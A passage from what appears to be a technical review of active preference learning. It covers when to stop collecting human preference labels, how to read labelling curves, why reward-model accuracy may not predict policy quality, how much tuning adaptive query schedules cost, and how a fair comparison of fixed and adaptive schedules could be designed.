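Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, base their stopping rule on a confidence interval for the reward gap between the two answers in each pair. They assume that a weighted sum of known features determines this gap. If the whole interval is above or below zero, the preferred answer is settled. An estimated gap of 2 ± 1.5 is settled, but a gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 isn't, because its interval, though narrower, includes zero. Labelling continues in rounds on the unsettled pairs and ends when none are left.

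This can save many labels when only a few pairs are close. In their example, there are as many pairs as features, and every pair has a gap of 1 except one, which has a small gap, $\epsilon$. A standard method that evens out the uncertainty needs labels in proportion to $d/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, while a method that concentrates on unsettled pairs needs them in proportion to $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

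The constants are large, however. In one test with only 100 simulated pairs, the researchers compared how many pairs each method had settled after 10,048 and 20,000 labels, or about 100 and 200 labels per pair. The version with a guarantee also repeats all the queries from its main rounds at the end, because its confidence intervals aren't valid for pairs chosen based on earlier labels.

Like warmTSOF, the rule can use most of its labels on pairs whose gaps are too small to matter much. A developer could instead count a pair as settled once its gap is known to be small. For real data, Zhao and Jun use a simpler version that always queries the pair furthest from being settled. It predicted preferences in Anthropic's dataset more accurately than five other methods, but it runs until a preset budget is used up.

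### Reading a labelling curve

Without a rule like this, a developer can plot the model's quality against the number of labels and stop when the curve is flat enough. ActiveUltraFeedback gives three rough points on such a curve for reward models. The starting model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2. About 40,000 labels were enough to match the 0.585 scored by a model trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset. DeltaUCB reached 0.629 with the full set of labels.

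| Labels | Score | Gain per 1,000 labels since the last point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | – |
| About 40,000 | About 0.585 | 0.0074 |
| About 60,800 | 0.629 | 0.0021 |

On average, each of the last 20,800 labels improved the result less than a third as much as each of the first 40,000. A developer who knows what 1,000 labels cost can decide whether another 0.002 is worth that much. The decision is easier for DRTS, which finished at 0.602, only 0.017 above its result at 40,000 labels, because Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

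Even DeltaUCB's final gain of 0.044 is doubtful. In a repeat of the pipeline with five random seeds, DeltaUCB's average score was 0.572, 0.057 below its score in the main results. The main results may have used better-tuned settings, but a difference that large between two reports of the same method could mask the entire gain. A developer should therefore repeat the training at each point before deciding that a curve is still rising.

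A developer who only wanted to run DPO could have stopped labelling long before the reward model levelled off, because policies did very well with 5,000 to 10,000 labels from DRTS or DeltaUCB.

Flat curves also make savings in labels look more impressive than they are. In the Reddit experiment, the methods' log-likelihoods lay mostly between −0.63 and −0.61, so the typical probability they gave to a person's actual reply rose from about 53% to 54%. BAL-PM did save 33% of the labels, but a developer who skipped it and stopped a third earlier would have lost only a fraction of a percentage point of that probability.

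A curve can level off for reasons other than having enough labels. Melo and colleagues note that labellers typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time, which limits how well any model can predict their replies. The test pairs can also go out of date, as a stop set can. A flat curve is therefore a reason to end the round and train the next policy, but not to stop collecting labels altogether.

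### Better reward models, worse policies

The bigger problem is that the curve usually measures the reward model, while the developer wants a good policy. Accuracy on held-out pairs counts every pair equally. Policy training favours the answers with the highest scores, so rare mistakes in scoring those answers matter far more than common mistakes in scoring mid-ranked ones.

Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except that one bad answer in 500 gets a very high score. A random pair includes such an answer 0.4% of the time, so the model ranks at least 99.6% of random pairs correctly. But if a system generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it keeps one of these bad answers. Reinforcement learning can do worse because it makes those answers more common.

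Wolf and colleagues found that the reward model's average scores moved closer to the true ones over four rounds. But the mismatch between the full spread of its scores and that of the true scores still grew in every round as the policy moved far from its starting point.

ActiveUltraFeedback's results show how badly one measure can predict the other. Across all nine selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested, the correlation between reward model gain and policy gain is about −0.05, or practically zero. This is mostly due to DeltaQwen, which produced the best policy and the worst reward model. Without it the correlation is 0.78, so reward model accuracy is a useful guide for most of the rules. (The policies learned from the same labels as the reward models, not from the reward models' scores, so this isn't a direct test of how well each reward model trains a policy.)

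Their choice of judge is a more direct example. An existing reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, while the language model they ended up using scored 0.744. But in early experiments, using the reward model's scores as labels produced significantly worse policies.

Zhao and Jun leave open how reward model accuracy relates to the final policy. Until that is known, the safest test is to have people compare the new policy's answers with the previous policy's. With 400 comparisons, the measured win rate is accurate to within about five percentage points, so 60% would justify another round, while 52% would be indistinguishable from no progress.

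This test needs few labels, but the developer has to train the new policy before running it. If gains level off after three rounds, as they did for Wolf and colleagues, the developer finds out only by running a fourth.

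## Do adaptive rules remove hand-tuned settings or replace them with others?

A developer might stop labelling once a new language model wins fewer than 55% of comparisons with the previous one. This stopping rule is adaptive, but someone still has to choose the 55% threshold. SPARQ, the kappa test and the information-gain rule also need numbers like this.

| Rule | What a person sets | What it means | Where the value came from |
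|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule (PEBBLE) | K, N and B | Steps between sessions, queries per session, total labels | Lee and colleagues tuned their settings for each task and tried several budgets |
| Uncertainty trigger (PR-LSVI) | Threshold ε | How much plausible rewards must disagree before the system asks | Wu and Sun calculate it from the run's length and a constant that the developer picks |
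| Progress trigger (SPARQ) | Patience | Steps without improvement before a query | One to two times the median episode length |
| | Worsening threshold | The fall in performance that starts a query | 5th to 10th percentile of the falls seen early in training |
| | Cooldown | Minimum wait between queries | Whatever value makes the query rate match a target |
| Information gain | Cost constant | Bits a query must provide to be worth asking | Bıyık and colleagues averaged values from 100 simulated users |
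| Stability (kappa) | Agreement threshold, number of checks | How closely successive models must agree, and for how long | Its developers suggest 0.99, three times in a row |
| Diversity | Distance measure, window, threshold | What counts as different, how many sessions to compare, how small a fall counts as level | No published values for preference queries |

SPARQ also keeps the label budget, so it replaces one interval with three settings. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H recommend tuning them "once per domain" and found no need to retune for each random seed, but they tried only one domain.

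The rule of thumb for the worsening threshold is a little strange. Read literally, it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of the falls seen early in training, so 95% of similar falls will exceed it and almost any dip will start a query. The intended threshold may have been one that only the largest 5% to 10% of falls exceed, which would make queries rare. Under the literal reading, the cooldown mostly determines the query rate. A person sets the cooldown to reach a target rate, which is not very different from choosing K.

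The cost constant in the information-gain rule is supposed to represent the value of a person's time, but Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on simulated users. For each one, they found the first point at which the match between the learned and true rewards stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. They then averaged the costs that would have ended labelling at those points. The constant therefore depends on two more choices, the width of the band and the number of queries. The procedure also requires the true reward, which is unknown for real users, so it can't be repeated with them.

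Counting settings is a poor way to compare rules, though, because some settings barely matter. A rule with six settings that hardly affect the result is easier to use than a rule with one that has to be exactly right. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, report on a contest between ten methods for choosing which wildlife recordings to label. In one entry, a schedule that put more labels early changed the score by less than 0.001. In another, the score fell from 0.502 to 0.464 without the method that kept each batch varied.

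### The price of tuning

B-Pref illustrates how large a search can be. For PrefPPO, their version of Christiano and colleagues' method, Lee and colleagues chose the Meta-world interval from 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 steps, and the session size from 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries. A full grid has 20 combinations. If each used, say, 10,000 labels, one run per combination would take 200,000 labels. A person who spent three to five seconds on each label would need 167 to 278 hours, or roughly four to seven working weeks.

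They may not have tried every combination, and some combinations would use fewer labels. Asking 50 queries every 64,000 steps takes 12.8 million steps to reach 10,000 labels, so a shorter run would end before reaching that number. But one run per combination is too few when results vary with the random seed.

An adaptive rule can take even more labels to tune. Testing three values for each of three settings means 27 combinations, or 270,000 labels at 10,000 per combination. If the tuned rule then saved 3,000 labels per run, it would take 90 runs to save as many labels as the tuning used.

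Developers can avoid most of this labelling when they work from a fixed, labelled dataset, because they can reuse the same labels for every combination. When training uses new queries, however, each schedule produces a different policy, which produces different clips, so labels from one combination are only partly useful for the next.

*ActiveGLAE* (2023), a benchmark for methods of choosing which examples to label when training language classifiers, calls a related problem the "validation paradox". Choosing queries carefully is meant to save labels, but checking the choices requires a labelled validation set. The benchmark avoids the paradox by not using one.

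Another option is a pilot, such as the one *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes for medical images, in which every candidate method uses 15% to 30% of the intended budget. The system then fits a curve to each method's results and estimates how many labels it would need to reach a target. It also calculates how much that estimate changes if the target is uncertain, which can reveal a sensitive threshold. But testing five methods at 20% each would use the entire budget if they shared no labels.

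### What simulated teachers hide

A simulated teacher can answer 200,000 queries at almost no cost, so a paper can report that its method needs 1,000 labels even if the search for its settings used a hundred times as many. The reported figure may still be true of the final run.

The search can also favour the wrong settings. Answering five queries every few minutes is no burden to a program, so the score doesn't penalise short intervals. A low uncertainty threshold also looks harmless, even if it would send people the kind of near-identical pairs that caused trouble for Hejna and Sadigh.

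The gap between simulated and human teachers also varies by task. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two on seven sets of recorded behaviour. The average scores were close, at 78.6 with a simulated teacher and 75.5 with people. But with people, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one Walker dataset and rose from 105.7 to 109.3 on a one-legged hopper. The recordings were fixed, so the comparison doesn't test the timing of queries, but it suggests that a developer can't apply one correction to every simulated result.

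Simulated studies also usually tune the model itself less than a practitioner could. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) calculates that a modest study, with five selection methods, ten rounds, five seeds and five datasets, has to train 1,250 models. Researchers therefore usually leave the models' settings alone. A practitioner runs the process once and can tune that one model, and a different selection method might then work best.

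### Do thresholds carry over between tasks?

Tuning a threshold would be much easier to justify if the same value worked on many tasks. PEBBLE's intervals between feedback sessions ranged from 5,000 steps for the robot arm to 30,000 for Quadruped, so a developer with a new robot has little guidance on which interval to choose. If the system instead held a session whenever the policy had changed by a set amount, the same amount might produce short intervals on the arm and long ones on Quadruped.

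A stopping rule could also end easy tasks early. Suppose five tasks need 200 labels each and five need 1,000, but nobody knows in advance which are which. A fixed budget large enough for every task gives each one 1,000 labels, for a total of 10,000. A stopping rule that takes 100 extra labels per task to confirm that it can stop uses 7,000.

For a threshold to carry over, it has to be in the right units. A fall of 2 points is trivial if the policy normally earns 900 and enormous if it earns 3. Lee and colleagues met this problem when they built B-Pref's simulated teachers, since no single cut-off for skipping a query suited every task's reward scale. They made the cut-off relative:

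$$\delta = \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}} \times 0.1$$

Here $H$ is the length of a clip, $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the policy's current average return. For a Walker that earns 400 points per 1,000-step episode, the cut-off for a 50-step clip is 2 points. Every task used the same value of 0.1, but this setting controlled the teacher's replies, not the schedule.

An advantage of ensemble disagreement is that the variance of a predicted probability lies between 0 and 0.25 on every task, so a threshold of 0.05 always refers to the same amount of disagreement. That amount may not mean the same risk of error on every task.

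The best evidence on whether settings transfer comes from classifiers. *Hitting the Target* (Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues, 2021) tested 13 stopping rules on nine datasets with three types of model, repeating each experiment 30 times. It used the settings recommended by each rule's inventors. Where they recommended several thresholds, it used the loosest, because rules with stricter thresholds often never stopped.

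Only six of the 13 rules stopped in every test. One of the others stops when the classifier's greatest remaining uncertainty drops to 0.01, which happened in 11% of tests, all on a single dataset. Four rules stopped too early, while accuracy was still rising quickly.

The kappa test did much better. With support vector machines, an older type of classifier, it always stopped, usually near the point where accuracy levelled off. With small neural networks, it failed to stop on one of the nine datasets, so it is realistic to worry that a reward model may never reach 0.99. Preference learning is probably harder, since these classifiers used fixed data and didn't have to keep up with a changing policy.

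Pullar-Strecker and colleagues found that many of the measurements tracked accuracy reasonably well, but the stopping conditions were less reliable. This supports plotting a measurement and letting a person decide when to stop, at least until someone has shown that a particular threshold works on similar tasks.

The right threshold also depends on what mistakes cost. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues calculate the total cost of a stopping point as

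$$C = (1-a)\,mn + jl$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $m$ is the cost of a mistake, $n$ is the number of predictions the model will make, $j$ is the number of labels and $l$ is the cost of one label. In one of their examples, an advertiser pays \$1 per label and loses \$20 per mistake over 2,000 predictions. One percentage point of accuracy is then worth \$400, or 400 labels. In the other, a model reads 336,000 mammograms, each mistake costs \$10,742 and each label costs \$13.60. The same percentage point is worth about \$36 million, or 2.7 million labels. No single level of stability could be the right place to stop in both cases.

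### False stops from repeated checks

A stopping rule has many chances to go wrong. Suppose a reward model is still improving, but noise makes its progress look flat in 5% of checks. If the system checks after each of 20 sessions and stops at the first flat result, the probability that it stops by mistake is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

A test that is wrong one time in twenty therefore ends labelling too early in almost two thirds of runs.

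Requiring two flat results in a row lowers that probability to about 4%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.2%. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also describes tracking a measurement over several rounds as more stable. These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If the system measures progress on the same test clips each time, an unlucky set can make several results look flat together. Each additional check also delays a correct stop by a session.

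Stopping labelling too early does more damage than asking for an unnecessary label, which wastes only a few seconds of someone's time. This is another reason for the system to pause labelling and keep checking whether to resume, instead of ending it permanently.

Some stopping tests remain valid however often the system checks them. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) describes one for finding the best of several options by asking a person to compare them in pairs. After each answer, the system estimates, for each rival, the probability that the current leader's value is more than 5% below that rival's. It stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less. Repeated checking doesn't invalidate the test because the calculation already uses every answer so far, and the system chose its questions using only those answers.

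In simulations that allowed up to two additional questions per option, the rule saved 11% to 36% of those questions. At most 9.5% of the runs it stopped lost more than the tolerance, just under the 10% limit.

The user sets only the 5% tolerance, but Calvo Pascual and Mazurek had to choose the 10% limit, the cap on questions, and a starting guess about how inconsistent people's answers are. For everyday use they recommend a guess of 0.6, based on a conventional limit on acceptable inconsistency in this kind of survey. If someone's answers are much less consistent than this guess assumes, the rule may stop too soon. The rule therefore replaces a hand-tuned setting with an assumption about how consistent people's answers are, which is easier to explain but can still be wrong.

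*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) handles repeated checks differently when testing language models. Its method stops testing when the range of plausible scores is narrow enough, whether or not the score is good. A lucky streak raises the score but does less to narrow the range. Stopping early shifted the scores by no more than 0.015 on average. A similar rule for reward models would measure accuracy to within a chosen margin before checking whether the learning curve was flat, but measuring accuracy takes more labels.

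### The case for keeping the schedule fixed

With a fixed schedule, a developer who needs 1,400 labels in ten sessions can book the labellers and know the bill before training starts. Adaptive rules make the staffing and the bill hard to predict. Under Chirra and colleagues' novelty rule, for example, one task used about twelve times as many labelled attempts as another.

Fixed schedules are also easier to repeat, because another team can copy K, N and B from a table. Under an adaptive rule, a different random seed changes the measurements, which changes the timing of the first query and everything after it. Noise can also make an adaptive rule stop after three sessions, and an unreachable threshold can make it continue forever. A fixed schedule can't fail in either of these ways, though it can be badly chosen.

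Simple timing has also performed well. Uniform sessions did about as well as the alternatives in B-Pref, and random queries matched SPARQ. The two best entries in McEwen and colleagues' contest both began by choosing varied recordings and later gave more weight to uncertain ones. One switched when the classifier's average uncertainty fell below a threshold, and the other switched after a fixed 250 labels. They scored 0.507 and 0.505, which is not a significant difference. The entries differed in other ways too, but using measured uncertainty to time the switch had no obvious advantage over setting the time in advance.

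*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty-based selection with random selection for language models, using equal numbers of labels. Uncertainty-based selection gave no consistent improvement, and each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long. It did help in one fragile case, when a small Gemma model learned to avoid harmful answers. Random selection sometimes ruined that model's general abilities, lowering its benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average with one of the judges, and uncertainty-based selection prevented this.

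Oh and colleagues tested how to choose which pairs to label, not when to request labels, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Still, if an uncertainty measure can't choose better pairs to label than chance, there is reason to doubt that it can choose better times to request labels.

Recent methods for robots mostly keep fixed schedules. Ni and colleagues' SENIOR takes the session interval and the number of queries as inputs. R4 also keeps preset session times but adapts other things, such as its rating classes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes how R4 starts with fine distinctions between poor clips and merges them once better clips appear. Habit may partly explain the fixed schedules, since a new method is easier to compare with PEBBLE if it uses a similar schedule.

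### Learning the schedule with meta-gradients

Lee and colleagues suggested in 2021 that meta-gradients could adjust the schedule during training. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this for preference queries.

In outline, let $\eta$ be a schedule setting, such as the probability of asking at each step, and let $\theta'(\eta)$ be the policy after it has trained for a while with that setting. If $J$ measures how good the policy is, the system would update the setting by

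$$\eta \leftarrow \eta + \alpha \frac{dJ(\theta'(\eta))}{d\eta}$$

If asking slightly more often would have produced a better policy, $\eta$ goes up.

$J$ is hard to measure. Using the learned reward would be circular, because a schedule that left the reward model overrating the policy would look successful. The true reward is available only in simulation, and human judgements of the policy require more labels. A query's effect may also take tens of thousands of steps to appear, and by then many other queries have affected the policy too. Someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and how long to train before measuring $J$.

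A more practical version would learn the schedule on many simulated tasks and then keep it fixed on new ones. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained their reward model in a similar way, but they set K and N by hand.

### What a fair test would look like

A test of adaptive scheduling should change only the timing and the number of queries, with every method choosing pairs in the same way. It could then proceed as follows:

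1. Tune every method on one group of tasks, freeze all the settings, and test on tasks that nobody used for tuning. McEwen and colleagues propose a similar rule for future contests, with test data from entirely new sources.
2. Give each method the same total number of labels, including those for tuning. With 20,000 labels and ten test tasks, an untuned uniform schedule gets 2,000 per task. An adaptive rule that spends 5,000 on tuning gets 1,500.
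3. Include uniform and random timing as baselines. Also replay the session times from an adaptive run in a new run with a different seed. If the replay does just as well, responding to the measurements added nothing.
4. Repeat the test with teachers that make mistakes, including more mistakes on clips that look alike.
5. Repeat it with people, and record their waiting time and interruptions as well as their labels.

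The test also needs enough runs. In Hu and colleagues' Walker experiments with 100 labels, final returns had a standard deviation of more than 130 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 106 runs of each schedule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50-point difference between two schedules. If people answered the queries, the runs for both schedules would require 21,200 labels, or 18 to 29 hours of answering. In their experiments with human labels, Christiano and colleagues did one run per robot task, and Hejna and Sadigh did two per method.
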